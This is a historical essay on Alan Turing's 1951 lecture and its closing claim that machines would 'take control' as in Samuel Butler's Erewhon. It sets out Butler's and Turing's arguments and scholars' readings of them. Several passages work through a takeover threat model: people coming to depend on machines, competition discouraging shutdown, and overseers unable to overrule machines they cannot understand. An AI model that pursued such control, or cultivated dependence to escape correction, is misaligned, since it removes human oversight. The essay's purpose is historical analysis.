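# Alan Turing's 1951 Remark on Samuel Butler's Erewhon and Machines Taking Control

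## The 1951 lecture and how it arrives at machine control

Alan Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951) is a short lecture he gave in Manchester on whether people could build a machine that thinks. Most of it describes how such a machine might learn. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," Turing wrote in the last sentence, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'."

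Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician. In 1936 he described the universal computing machine, an abstract device that can carry out any calculation given the right instructions, and during the Second World War he broke the German navy's Enigma cipher. From 1948 he was deputy director of the Computing Machine Laboratory at Manchester University. Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was an English novelist and satirist. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, the narrator visits a country whose people have destroyed their machines. The novel includes the Book of the Machines, the treatise that persuaded them to do so.

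When Turing spoke about machines taking control in 1951, computers were few and limited. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes the British ones. Cambridge's EDSAC, which had 3,000 valves, had been working since May 1949, though in its early days it typically ran for only minutes between failures. Manchester installed a Ferranti Mark 1 in February 1951. The computer Turing had designed for the National Physical Laboratory was not complete until late that year. These machines were used for calculations on the orbits of minor planets, X-ray crystallography and Britain's first atomic bomb. Maurice Wilkes, who designed the EDSAC, told radio listeners in June 1951 that the electronic digital machines in operation could be counted on the fingers of one hand, and that nobody had yet programmed one to play bridge.

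Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, surveyed BBC talks on mechanical intelligence from 1946 to 1956 and found no speaker who seriously called the existing computers brain-like. The speakers disagreed over whether later machines of the same type might be. Of the mathematicians and engineers, Turing most clearly thought they might.

### The occasion and the date

Sources differ on what kind of event the lecture was. The Turing Digital Archive's catalogue of Turing's papers at King's College, Cambridge, lists *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (c. 1951) as a lecture to the '51 Society at Manchester. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004), an annotated collection of Turing's main papers, describes it as a talk on *The '51 Society*, a radio discussion programme that the BBC Home Service produced at its Manchester studio. Each week a guest spoke and a panel then discussed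 the talk. The regular panellists included Max Newman, the professor of mathematics who had brought Turing to Manchester, the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and Peter Hilton, a younger mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking.

These could easily be two descriptions of one event, and there is some evidence for a radio broadcast. The programme certainly existed, because Wolfson College, Oxford, in its entry for *National Superiority and Inferiority*, lists a 45-minute edition of *The Fifty-One Society* that the Home Service's North Region broadcast in March 1958. Copeland also prints Turing's text with the BBC's permission, which suggests that the BBC was involved.

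But Copeland's stated source for the programme is an interview with Hilton in June 2001. Hilton was a good witness because he sat on the panel, but he was recalling it fifty years later. Copeland first published his edition of the text in 1999, in a chapter called "A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts on Machine Intelligence", and this text was presumably the lecture. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges also treats it as a lecture, separate from the broadcasts, on his website *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*. Turing's mother, Sara Turing, goes straight from the BBC series of May and June 1951 to a radio discussion in January 1952 in her chapter *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a reissue of her 1959 biography.

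The same uncertainty explains why the archive dates the lecture only "c. 1951". According to Copeland, the programme was named after the year it first aired and ran for several years, so its name rules out a date before 1951 but not a later one. Sara Turing calls "Can Digital Computers Think?", the BBC talk of 15 May 1951, her son's first broadcast. If she was right, and Hilton was right about the programme, the 1951 lecture came after that date.

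### The typescripts and the printed texts

King's College holds three copies of the lecture. Folder AMT/B/4 contains two versions on 16 sheets, one with pages numbered 1 to 10 and the other with pages numbered 96 to 101, so the second may have once belonged to a longer document. The third copy, AMT/B/20, is a typescript of six sheets. According to the Turing Digital Archive, it did not appear in the catalogues of 1977 and 1985.

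The lecture was published after Turing's death. Sara Turing included it in her 1959 biography of him, with some errors, according to Copeland. The journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed it in 1996 as a "posthumous essay". Copeland's edition, published in 1999 and again in *The Essential Turing*, follows a copy in AMT/B/4 labelled "Typist's Typescript".

The 1996 and 2004 texts differ in small ways throughout, but one difference affects the sense. It occurs where Turing explains why intellectuals need not fear for their jobs. In the 1996 text, they would have "plenty to do in trying, say, to keep one's intelligence up to" the machines' standard. In Copeland's 2004 text, they would have plenty to do "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", followed by "i.e." and the remark about keeping up. Copeland explains that the extra words are handwritten on the typist's copy, with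 a note in the margin that they come from Turing's own typescript. On that evidence, the words are Turing's and the typist probably omitted them. The journal described its text as a reprint, so the gap may come from the 1959 biography.

With the words restored, the intellectuals' new job is to work out what the machines are saying. This is a rather stronger picture than one of people struggling to keep up. The control sentence has the same wording in both texts.

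### How the machine learns

Turing opens the lecture with a slogan he intends to dispute, "You cannot make a machine to think for you." He suggests that people believe it because the machines they know do one job over and over. Logicians have less reason to believe it, because they know that a machine could in theory check any proof in *Principia Mathematica*, the system in which Whitehead and Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It could even search for a proof or disproof of any given formula. If neither exists, the machine runs forever, which Turing compares to mathematicians working for centuries on Fermat's last theorem without settling it.

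A better objection, from Gödel's theorem, is that however the machine is built, it will give no answer to some questions that a mathematician could answer. Turing himself had proved a closely related result in 1936, that no machine can correctly settle every question of a certain kind about how other machines will behave.

Turing replies that these results apply to a machine that never makes mistakes. Mathematicians make mistakes, and he thinks the danger of error is "an unavoidable corollary" of the power to hit on a new method. He observes that the most reliable people are not usually those with really new ideas. So the fair comparison is with a machine that is also sometimes wrong. Copeland traces the point to a 1947 lecture, in which Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, because people forgive a mathematician's blunders while trying out a technique but would not forgive a computer's.

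A machine that may be wrong is worth listening to only if it is right often enough, and Turing sees that this standard is hard to define precisely. Requiring the machine to produce every true statement sooner or later is not sufficient, because a machine that prints all possible statements would meet that requirement. Its output would be worthless, since it would print falsehoods about as often as truths. Turing concludes that the only test is how the machine actually reacts to circumstances.

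Turing said that one could build a very elaborate machine to pass any given range of tests, but it would give itself away by repeating the same mistake, and nobody could argue it out of the error. He would be more impressed by a simple machine that became elaborate by learning from experience, which he had called a child machine in a 1950 paper. Copeland suggests that learning is also Turing's final answer to the objection from Gödel. Each time a teacher gives the machine a better method, it formally becomes a different machine, and the limits of the old one no longer apply. This answer works only while the new methods come from outside. A machine that improves itself by a fixed rule is still one machine, however it changes its own instructions, and Turing then has to rely on the point about mistakes.

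If the builder chose each lesson to force the machine into a shape planned in advance, that would be nearly as bad as hiding a man inside. So Turing splits the work between two people. A schoolmaster teaches the machine through a typewriter keyboard and may not know in detail how it works. A mechanic keeps it running and may return it to an earlier state if it seems to have gone wrong, but may not teach. Turing divides the work this way to stop the mechanic from cheating, not to depict people who no longer understand their own machines, and he says that nobody would bother with the rule in the experimental stages.

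The machine has a memory that lists, in order of time, everything anyone has said to it, everything it has said, and every move and card it has played. It also has what Turing calls "indexes of experiences". One might list words and when they occurred, and another might list patterns of pieces on a Go board. When the machine has to choose, it looks up the features of its present situation, finds what it did in similar situations before, and checks whether the outcome was good or bad. Suppose a corner pattern has come up in three earlier games of Go, and the machine made the same reply each time, which worked twice and failed once. Turing would start with a crude rule that follows the majority of past outcomes, so the machine would play the reply again. The memory could later grow to include the machine's own past states, so that it "would begin to remember what its thoughts had been", and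 the machine might work out a better rule by studying this record. Copeland knows of no other place where Turing mentions these indexes.

All this needs some notion of a good outcome, so the schoolmaster has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine comes to treat whatever has regularly accompanied pleasure as desirable, and whatever has regularly accompanied pain as undesirable. After a while the schoolmaster's anger is enough, and he can stop using the cane. Copeland explains that Turing had described the mechanism in more detail in a 1948 report. Pleasure tends to fix the machine's present character, while pain tends to break it up and let it vary at random again.

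Turing adds one more part, a tape of random 0s and 1s that the machine uses in making its choices. He had explained the reason in his 1950 paper, using the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count up from 51 or pick numbers at random, but counting up may start with a long stretch that contains no solutions. The only answer to this puzzle is 81, which counting up reaches on the 31st try, while random guessing without repeats would take about 75 tries on average. But Turing expected a learning machine to have a great many satisfactory ways of behaving, and random search looks much better when there are many scattered solutions.

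The experimenter can also fix some of the machine's choices instead of leaving them to the tape. If he fixes ten choices, each with two options, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible sequences, so a machine that leaves every choice to the tape has one chance in 1,024 of making the same ten. Hence Turing's remark that "about one machine in 1024 or more" would develop as far as the one with the fixed choices. Anyone who built 1,024 machines without fixed choices would have roughly a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one that matched on all ten. Turing warns that the one-in-1,024 figure is loose, because "degree of development" is a matter of judgement and because the machine with the fixed choices may also have been lucky in its other choices. By fixing choices, he says, one could "control the development of the machine to some extent". This is the first use of the word "control" in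 the lecture, and it refers to people controlling a machine.

### The step from intelligence to control

In the last paragraph Turing leaves the design alone and asks what would happen if someone built the thing. His reasoning, in numbered steps, is this:

1. Machines of this kind are possible. He assumes it "for the sake of argument".
2. Building them would meet great opposition, unless religious toleration has come a long way since Galileo, and intellectuals would oppose it for fear of losing their jobs. They would probably be wrong about the jobs.
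3. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers".
4. The machines would not die.
5. They could converse with each other and so sharpen their wits.
6. Therefore, at some stage, we should have to expect them to take control.

The conclusion is conditional, since everything hangs on the opening assumption, and "at some stage" could mean any date at all.

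The intellectuals' opposition does not support Turing's conclusion and, if anything, counts against it, because people who object strongly enough might stop the machines from ever existing. His conclusion depends on their opposition failing, but he does not say why it would.

Turing's claim that machines would soon outstrip us is also less secure than it sounds, because the machine he has just described learns lesson by lesson from one schoolmaster, and nothing in its design makes it quicker than a child. The best support comes from his next two remarks, that machines would not die and that they could talk to each other. When a person who has spent fifty years mastering a subject dies, the next person has to begin again (books help, but each reader still has to learn what is in them). A machine that does not die keeps its indexes and goes on adding to them. Machines that can talk to each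 other can also learn from one another instead of waiting for the schoolmaster.

That is a decent argument for machines becoming more intelligent than people, but not yet for their taking control. Being more intelligent than someone often doesn't mean having power over them. Ministers, for example, stay in charge of advisers who are cleverer than they are. The machine in the lecture has no hands or feet and can act on the world only through a typewriter. The schoolmaster has a key that causes it pain, and the mechanic can restore it to its state a week earlier. Turing does not say what becomes of the keys or the mechanic, or why the machines would want to be in charge, though he does mention turning off the power in his May 1951 broadcast.

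The "therefore" needs another premise. It could be that a machine much cleverer than its keepers will eventually find a way round them, but nothing in the lecture supports that. Or it could be that people will rely more and more on the machines' judgement, until they have authority only in name. The handwritten words in the typescript support this a little, since people who spend their days trying to understand what the machines are trying to say are in a poor position to overrule them. Turing states neither premise. Instead of explaining how machines would take control, he refers his audience to Butler, whose account does depend heavily on people coming to need their machines. Anyone who had not read *Erewhon* would have had to accept the step without an argument.

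## What Erewhon says about machines taking control

The narrator of Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) crosses a mountain range into a country whose officials are appalled by his watch. He learns the full reason much later, when an antiquary gives him an old treatise. Some five hundred years earlier, a professor of hypothetics (the study of imaginary cases) had convinced the country that machines would supplant the human race. A civil war between machinists and anti-machinists killed about half the population. The winners wrecked all but the simpler machines and burned the books on mechanics.

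The Book of the Machines is the narrator's translation of that treatise, with gaps where he could not follow it. Butler writes as a traveller translating a professor, so his own opinion is hard to find.

### The professor's argument

The professor begins by arguing that machines may one day become conscious. Anyone who had seen the earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust would have denied that conscious creatures could ever come from it. So the fact that the engines of his day seem mindless does not prove that their descendants will be. He spends many pages on this, including one on the "low cunning" of a potato that sends its shoots towards a cellar window. But his case for machines taking control hardly depends on consciousness, because the later steps would work just as well if no machine ever felt anything.

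He fears the speed at which machines are developing. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and asks his readers to consider how far machines have come in the last thousand. He admits that existing machines are all harmless. But he thinks they are to future machines as the early reptiles are to man, and he doesn't expect human powers to grow to match.

People improve machines because it pays them. Animals advance, the professor says, because they struggle with one another and the stronger ones breed. Machines cannot struggle, so people do it on their behalf. A mill owner who keeps old looms, for example, loses trade to a neighbour who buys better ones. When he replaces his old looms, he does for looms what a breeder does for cattle. He does it to stay in business and need not care about the progress of looms. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and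 Dorin, 2018), a history of early writing on self-reproducing machines, describes this as humans and machines evolving together in a process driven by market economics.

The professor argues that machines have a reproductive system even though they do not bear young. He points out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people are part of the machines' system in the same way. He also thinks it does not matter that no steam engine is the child of another. One set of machines makes each part, and other machines and people put the parts together, so he concludes that a complicated machine is really "a city or society". Taylor and Dorin identify the idea that machines reproduce collectively, not individually, as what the novel adds to Butler's earlier writing.

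The clover comparison is the weakest part of the treatise, because people can decide to stop building engines but a bee cannot decide to let clover die out. The professor's better answer is that anyone who stops alone will lose out to competitors who carry on.

The professor next argues that people depend on machines, and that the longer they use one, the harder it is to give up. He thinks that if every machine vanished overnight, along with all knowledge of how to make more, humanity would be extinct in six weeks. Even losing just steam power would be a disaster. The population has grown because steam helps to feed it, so taking steam away would be like doubling the population without adding any food.

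His opponents say that a machine is scrapped when it stops being useful, so people will always be in charge. He answers that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", so there is no moment at which anyone hands over power, and he points to the number of people who already spend their whole lives tending machines. Some people hope that human moral influence will keep the machines in order, but he would not put much trust in a machine's moral sense.

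The professor reports that others do not mind the prospect of machines taking control. They expect the machines to treat people as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, and they think most of mankind will accept any arrangement that brings better food and clothing at a lower price. The professor does not dispute their forecast, but he finds it revolting. He asks his country to stop all mechanical progress and destroy every improvement of the last three hundred years, though not all machines, because people could no longer survive losing them all. The Erewhonians settle on 271 years after a long quarrel over whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen used.

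Butler includes one serious reply, from a second writer who says that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A man digging with a spade has lengthened his forearm, and man is a "machinate mammal". If that is right, it makes little sense to worry about machines taking control, because a spade has no more interests of its own than an arm has. This writer fears instead that machines will make life so easy that the human body wastes away. In the novel, this fear comes from the man defending machines, who loses the argument, but Taylor and Dorin present it as Butler's own concern about them.

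### Machines that never rule

In *Erewhon*, the professor predicts that machines will take control, and his readers act in time to prevent it. No machine in the story governs or disobeys anyone. The only uprising is a human one, which the professor calls "our rebellion" against the machines' infant power.

This makes it odd that *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) says the novel envisioned "a revolution of the machines". Butler does use the word "revolution" for the predicted change of masters, but the people who are content to become domestic animals say that it is at least ten thousand years away, that it will be too gradual to shock anyone, and that people and machines will never want such different things that they fight. A reader who took Gonçalves's phrase to mean a revolt would misunderstand the novel. *'The Other Dream' of Erewhon* (Genov, 2024) comes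 closer by calling it a "discreet rebellion", though even that suggests that the machines intend to rebel.

Turing's remark that machines would take control "in the way that is mentioned" in Erewhon is hard to read as a reference to conquest, because the novel describes only a slow loss of independence by people who benefit from the machines. Turing also leaves out the end of the story, in which the opponents of machines won, although his own forecast depends on the opponents of thinking machines failing.

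### Where the idea came from and whether Butler meant it

Butler first published the idea nine years before the novel, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed on 13 June 1863, while he was living in New Zealand. He signed it "Cellarius". The letter already contains much of the professor's case, including the comparison with horses and dogs and the comfortable life that people would lead under the machines. Butler then abruptly demands "war to the death" against every machine. He adds that anyone who calls this impossible only proves that the mischief is already done.

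Two years later, Butler answered his own argument in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), a letter that *The Press* printed on 29 July 1865 and the online archive NZETC reproduces. He treats machines as limbs outside the body and calls it "a mistake" to think of them as animals and expect their final triumph. He blames the mistake on a previous correspondent of the paper, who was Butler himself. Earlier that month, a London paper, the *Reasoner*, had published his enlarged version of the original argument. Both sides therefore appeared within four weeks, years before he put them together in the novel.

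Several reviewers of *Erewhon* thought Butler was mocking Darwin's theory of evolution by applying it to steam engines in the machine chapters. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872, writing that few things would be more distasteful to him than laughing at Darwin. He hinted that his real target was another book that misused analogy, but would not name it.

Samuel Butler had already named his target in private, in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872. It was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it with the course of nature. In the letter, Samuel Butler calls the theory that machines will supplant people "obviously absurd". He says that he first developed it "for mere fun" and put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd claim plausible. He had kept quiet about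 the target partly because the book already contained as much heresy as it could bear, and partly because an explanation would have spoiled the effect.

The letter is the best evidence of what Butler intended, but he had a reason to play down anything serious in the chapters. He admired Darwin and was afraid he had insulted him. Eight days later he was a guest of the Darwins, according to an entry in Emma Darwin's diary that the Darwin Correspondence Project cites. By 1901 he had less reason to worry, and his preface to the revised edition traces the history of the machine chapters without calling them a joke. He says there that the second view, of machines as limbs, led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit*, which he still believed to be "quite sound".

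Later readers have disagreed about how much of Butler's argument to believe. The historian Lewis Mumford thought that only the call to destroy all machines should be treated with skepticism, according to *darwin among the machines*, a page on Joost Rekveld's website about the 1863 letter. Taylor and Dorin say Butler wrestled with the subject throughout his career.

Butler probably never believed that machines would rule, but he seriously asked where a living body ends and its tools begin. If so, Turing took his forecast from the side of the debate that Butler called absurd and left out the side Butler came to believe.

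### Butler's steps and the gap in Turing's argument

Turing's argument overlaps with that of Butler's professor, although Turing's closing paragraph relies on machines that learn, do not die and can talk to each other, while the professor relies on selection and dependence. The professor also imagines a day when machines will hear each other without a driver's ears and have a language as intricate as ours. Turing's 1950 paper compared teaching a child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in the role of natural selection, a role that Butler's 1863 letter gives to usefulness to people.

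Butler and Turing differ more over what a superior machine would be like. Butler's machines die, and people bury them or turn the remains into new machines. His professor admires calculating engines because they never make arithmetic mistakes, whereas Turing thought a machine that never made mistakes could not be intelligent. Butler's machines improve from one generation to the next, while Turing's improves during its own life. This difference helps explain why Turing expected machines to overtake us soon after they began to think, and why even the relaxed Erewhonians spoke of ten thousand years.

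Most of the steps in Butler's argument do not help Turing show that more intelligent machines would take control. Butler's point about how fast machines improve only supports what Turing already says about intelligence, and his point about machines reproducing has little to do with control.

Dependence helps explain how machines could take control. Suppose a town relies on a machine to run its food supply. Turing's mechanic could still turn it off, but people would go hungry, so he leaves it running. Competition also discourages turning machines off, because a town that gave up its machine out of caution would fall behind the towns that kept theirs. Neither step requires the machines to want power, and Turing gives them no motive for wanting it. Butler may have meant the biology as a parody, but the economic reasoning is ordinary and doesn't depend on the comparison with clover and bees.

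Dependence alone would not put machines in control, since people would starve without wheat but are not governed by it. Butler's argument also needs a reason to think that the machines would make the decisions, and Turing supplies one. The two arguments are stronger together, because people who need machines to live and cannot follow the machines' reasoning have no good way to overrule them.

Even the combined argument has limits. In the 1863 letter, Butler stresses that machines would need people for fuel and repairs, which would give people something to bargain with. The Erewhonians also did stop the machines, though with terrible losses. At most, Turing could conclude from Butler that machines will probably end up in control unless people accept great losses to prevent it. That is weaker than the control sentence, in which Turing writes that we "have to expect" it. The combined argument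 is also a reconstruction, since Turing never says which parts of the treatise he had in mind.

### How Turing came to the book

There is good evidence that Turing knew *Erewhon*. His mother recalled in her biography of him that in his late teens he was particularly fond of it and of Dickens's *The Pickwick Papers*. She added a guess that *Erewhon* "possibly set him to think about the construction of an actual intelligent machine". She printed the 1951 lecture in the same book, so the lecture's sentence about machines taking control may well have given her the idea.

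The novel also came up in a public argument about Turing's work. On 9 June 1949 the Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture in London, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", in which he said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. *The Times* reported the lecture the next day and printed Turing's response the day after. Turing saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field that the human intellect covers. He would not even rule out sonnets, though he thought another machine would appreciate a machine's sonnet better.

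On 14 June *The Times* published a letter from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk of Downside Abbey, urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. Even materialists, he wrote, would have to guard themselves "like Butler's Erewhonians, against the possible hostility of the machines". Trethowan added the hostility, since the professor's machines in *Erewhon* bear no malice. On 25 June the *British Medical Journal* published Jefferson's lecture with an editorial, "Mind, Machine, and Man". Gonçalves reports that the editorial also invoked *Erewhon* and urged scientists to keep their distance from Turing's research.

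Gonçalves sees Turing's later mentions of Butler as an ironic answer to these critics. The timing fits, since the first came in October 1950 and the second in the 1951 lecture. His reading would also explain why Turing chose Erewhon, which his opponents had used as a warning and he could use as a plain forecast. But Turing does not mention Trethowan or the editorial in the lecture, and he had known the book since his youth, so he could have thought of it on his own.

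The October 1950 mention is in the bibliography of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing's paper in the journal *Mind*. The body of the paper does not discuss Butler. The bibliography entry lists chapters 23 to 25 of *Erewhon*, the three chapters of the Book of the Machines, so by then Turing knew where in the novel the argument was. The entry also dates the novel to 1865, seven years too early. "Lucubratio Ebria" and the *Reasoner* article both appeared in 1865, and Butler gives that date for the article in his 1901 preface to the novel. Turing may have taken the wrong date from the preface, or he may have misremembered.

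A friend, the young literary critic P. N. Furbank, could also have kept Butler in Turing's mind. Furbank published a study of Butler with Cambridge University Press in 1948 and first met Turing at the end of that summer. He became one of Turing's closest friends and later his executor. His book covers Butler's ideas about life and mechanism, including the puzzle of whether, if living things are only complicated machines, we should say that nothing has a mind or that everything does. The two may have discussed this, but only the friendship and the book are documented. If Sara Turing was right about what her son read as a teenager, Furbank cannot have introduced him to *Erewhon*.

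## Whether Turing meant it as a joke, a satire or a forecast

Turing may have been joking, since he ended the 1951 lecture by pointing to a satirical novel. Denis Williams, who knew him at King's College, recalled that he liked to work out absurd projects in mock-serious detail, such as faking prehistoric cave paintings. But Williams also said that in intellectual matters everything had to ring true for Turing, and that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Turing's other writings on the subject are a better guide to what he meant, because he kept returning to it between 1947 and 1951.

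### What Turing wrote before and around the lecture

On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, the computer he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory. Copeland prints the text. Turing divided the people who would work with the machine into masters, who would write its programs, and servants, who would feed it with cards and repair it. He expected the machine to take over both jobs in time. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants, and programs would replace the masters as their techniques became routine. The masters might refuse to let this happen, he said, and protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". He called this resistance to the machines "a very real danger".

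In the same lecture he said that people intended at first to treat the machines as slaves, giving them only jobs that the user understood completely. He asked whether they always had to be used this way. A machine that could alter its own instructions might become like a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work.

In 1948 Turing wrote a report for the Laboratory called "Intelligent Machinery". The Laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, dismissed it as a schoolboy's essay, and Turing never published it. The report begins with five reasons why people assume that machines cannot be intelligent. The first is that people are unwilling to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. Turing added that intellectuals have more to lose than others, and that everyone who admits the possibility agrees it would be very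 disagreeable. He thought it indisputable that another animal species could supersede us in theory, and found that prospect almost as disagreeable. The second reason is a religious belief that building such machines is "Promethean irreverence", after the Titan who stole fire from the gods.

Turing replied that both objections were purely emotional and did not really need refuting. This is partly fair, because a disagreeable outcome can still be possible. But he also admitted that anyone influenced by them would be left "rather uneasy about the whole project", at least for the present.

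In his 1950 paper in *Mind*, Turing reworked objection (a) as the "heads in the sand" objection, which says that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they cannot exist. He wrote that people like to believe man is necessarily superior to the rest of creation, because then man is in no danger of losing "his commanding position". He again expected intellectuals to feel this most strongly. He replied that such people needed consolation more than refutation, and might look for it in the transmigration of souls. This is plainly a joke about people who refuse to consider the possibility, which Turing himself did not treat as ridiculous.

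In the May 1951 broadcast, Turing asked where we would be if a machine thought more intelligently than we do. He said that even if we could keep such machines subservient, perhaps by cutting their power at the right times, we would "as a species, feel greatly humbled". The pig or the rat could in theory supersede us too, he said, but we have lived with them for so long without their becoming much more intelligent that we no longer worry about it, and we feel that it could not happen for several million years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and said it could certainly give us anxiety.

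Turing repeatedly suggested that machines might match or surpass people, but the 1951 lecture is the only one of these sources in which he says we should expect them to take control. In 1947 he expected machines to take over jobs, and in the May 1951 broadcast he left open whether people could keep them subservient. The repetition is good evidence that he was serious about machines surpassing us, but weaker evidence that he was serious about them taking control.

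### Comic strips and mockery

In his introduction to the 1951 lecture, Copeland calls the closing vision "hackneyed" and "comic-strip stuff". He seems to mean that the picture has since become a cliché, which is no evidence that Turing was joking when he drew it. Gonçalves takes the words as a suggestion that the remarks were childish comedy, but he does not quote the next sentence. There Copeland says that these images show Turing's "profound grasp" of what a universal machine could do, at a time when the only existing computers were tiny.

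Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, argues that Turing was gently making fun of people who feared machines, though with a "serious edge". Newspapers had voiced such fears in the mid-1940s, warning that "the controlled monster" could become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". Anyone who remembered those articles might have heard Turing's sentence about machines taking control as a parody of them. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an Oxford University Press blog article, makes the stronger claim that Turing cited *Erewhon* to signal that his words were ironic.

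The case for mockery looks much weaker when the quotations are read in context. Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in the lecture and the pig and the rat in the broadcast, yet the blog article treats the mention of *Erewhon* as a sign that the remark about the pig and the rat was ironic. Proudfoot presents the same remark as a dry response to the press protests that followed Turing's comments to *The Times*, but those comments date from 1949, two years before the broadcast. Turing had already compared machines with a rival animal species in the 1948 report, before the protests and in a document that newspaper readers would never see.

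Neither article includes Turing's next point about the pig and the rat, that the danger from machines is much closer. He was using the animals as a contrast, and he went on to explain why machines are the more worrying case, so it is unlikely that he meant to show the fear was silly. Oxford University Press also reports that he called the prospect "remote", but leaves out the words "but not astronomically remote".

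Mentioning *Erewhon* does not clearly signal this kind of irony, because accounts of Butler's target differ. Proudfoot says that Butler was ridiculing opponents of the machine age, but Butler told Darwin that he was mocking a theologian's use of analogy.

The setting of the broadcast also counts against reading the remark as mockery. Jones found that the speakers in the BBC series, except Turing, repeatedly reassured listeners that their work was not leading to "electronic brains". Turing remarked that speakers on this subject customarily offered a grain of comfort by saying that a machine could never imitate some particularly human characteristic, and he said that he could offer no such comfort. If he had thought the public was panicking over nothing, he could easily have said so here.

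The only review of the talk that Jones could find was by Martin Armstrong in *The Listener*, a BBC weekly. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it misused the word "think", and he argued with Turing as if Turing meant what he said. He took the question "where would we be?", though, as one that other people ask. This supports a more modest version of Proudfoot's reading, in which Turing began by describing a common fear rather than his own. But Turing then called the danger from machines closer than the one from animals, and nothing suggests that he was still speaking for other people.

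Proudfoot is right that Turing was teasing people, and perhaps right that he almost welcomed the humiliation. He was teasing them about their confidence that no machine could ever equal them.

### Frankenstein and Mary Shelley

In his 1983 biography of Turing, Hodges wrote that "there was a Shelley in him, but there was also a Frankenstein". Shelley is the poet Percy Shelley, to whom the neurosurgeon Jefferson had compared Turing in a letter to Turing's mother. By Frankenstein, the scientist in Mary Shelley's novel who brings a creature to life and then abandons it in horror, Hodges meant "the proud irresponsibility of pure science".

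Hodges was describing Turing's attitude to science in general, not interpreting the sentence about machines taking control. The comparison with Frankenstein also fits badly in its details. Turing spent much of the 1951 lecture on how somebody should educate the machine, whereas Frankenstein neglects his creature's education. Turing also did not want to manufacture a person. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh.

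An inventor could still be irresponsible without making a creature of flesh, though. A schoolmaster could teach a machine with great care and never ask what would happen when it outgrew him, but Turing did ask. This may be why the computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote in 2007 that Turing "was his own Mary Shelley", someone who supplied the disturbing story along with the invention. McDermott's comparison suits the 1951 lecture better than Hodges's does, but it makes Turing sound more alarmed than he was, because people die in *Frankenstein* and Turing never mentions any harm worse than humiliation.

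### A satire on intellectuals

In the most detailed interpretation, Gonçalves reads the remarks as a utopian satire aimed at intellectuals who would give up independent thought to keep their power. On this reading, Turing's child machines would learn from individual people, not from governments or large companies. They would do work once considered intellectual, bring the intellectuals down to everyone else's level, and so help spread power more evenly. In *Passed the Turing Test*, Gonçalves (2024) also applies this reading to the 1947 lecture, and thinks Turing was suggesting that automation should affect everyone equally instead of always displacing the lower class of workers.

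Part of this reading is well supported. Turing mocked or criticised intellectuals in 1947, 1948, 1950 and the 1951 lecture, and he had particular opponents to annoy. In November 1946 Darwin and the mathematical physicist Douglas Hartree both wrote to *The Times* to play down talk of an "electronic brain", and Darwin insisted that the new machines would in no way replace thought. Hodges reads Turing's remark about gibberish, made three months later, as a response to Darwin's letter.

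The political programme is much harder to find in what Turing wrote. In 1947 he predicted that the masters would lose their work, but he did not say that this would be fair, and he expected the servants to lose theirs too. In the 1951 lecture he says that intellectuals are probably wrong to fear for their jobs, which does not fit well with the idea that the machines are meant to unseat them. He also has the machines take control, not ordinary people. The words "our feeble powers" in the lecture and "as a species" in the broadcast refer to everyone, including Turing. The evidence for machines in the hands of individuals is thin. Newman remembered Turing imagining proud owners repeating the funny things their machines had said that morning.

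Turing could have intended satire and still made the forecast sincerely. Gonçalves accepts that Turing believed such machines were possible, and Turing could have expected them to take control while also enjoying telling the people who would like it least.

### A forecast that Turing believed

The simplest interpretation is that Turing meant the remark as a forecast. He wrote that it "seems probable" that machines would soon outstrip us, and that we "should have to expect" them to take control, which are ordinary ways of making a prediction. The phrase "for the sake of argument" applies only to the assumption that thinking machines are possible. Turing was asking sceptics to grant that assumption, but he already believed it himself. Earlier in the lecture he had contended that people could build machines that would simulate the human mind very closely.

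A private letter supports this. In about June 1951 Turing wrote to Beatrice Worsley, a computer pioneer, that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what machines and brains can do would fail. In the letter, which Gonçalves prints, he said a thinking machine would be "another species of the thinking genus", never a man. Gonçalves describes him as only half serious when he counted machines among the species. Yet Turing used the same idea in this technical letter to a colleague, where he had no public to provoke.

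He was also cautious in the letter, where he wrote that a machine might need more storage than we would ever have, or that we might have enough and never find the right program. He expressed similar doubt in the broadcast with the words "if it comes at all". In public and in private, he seems to have thought that machines could surpass us but might never do so.

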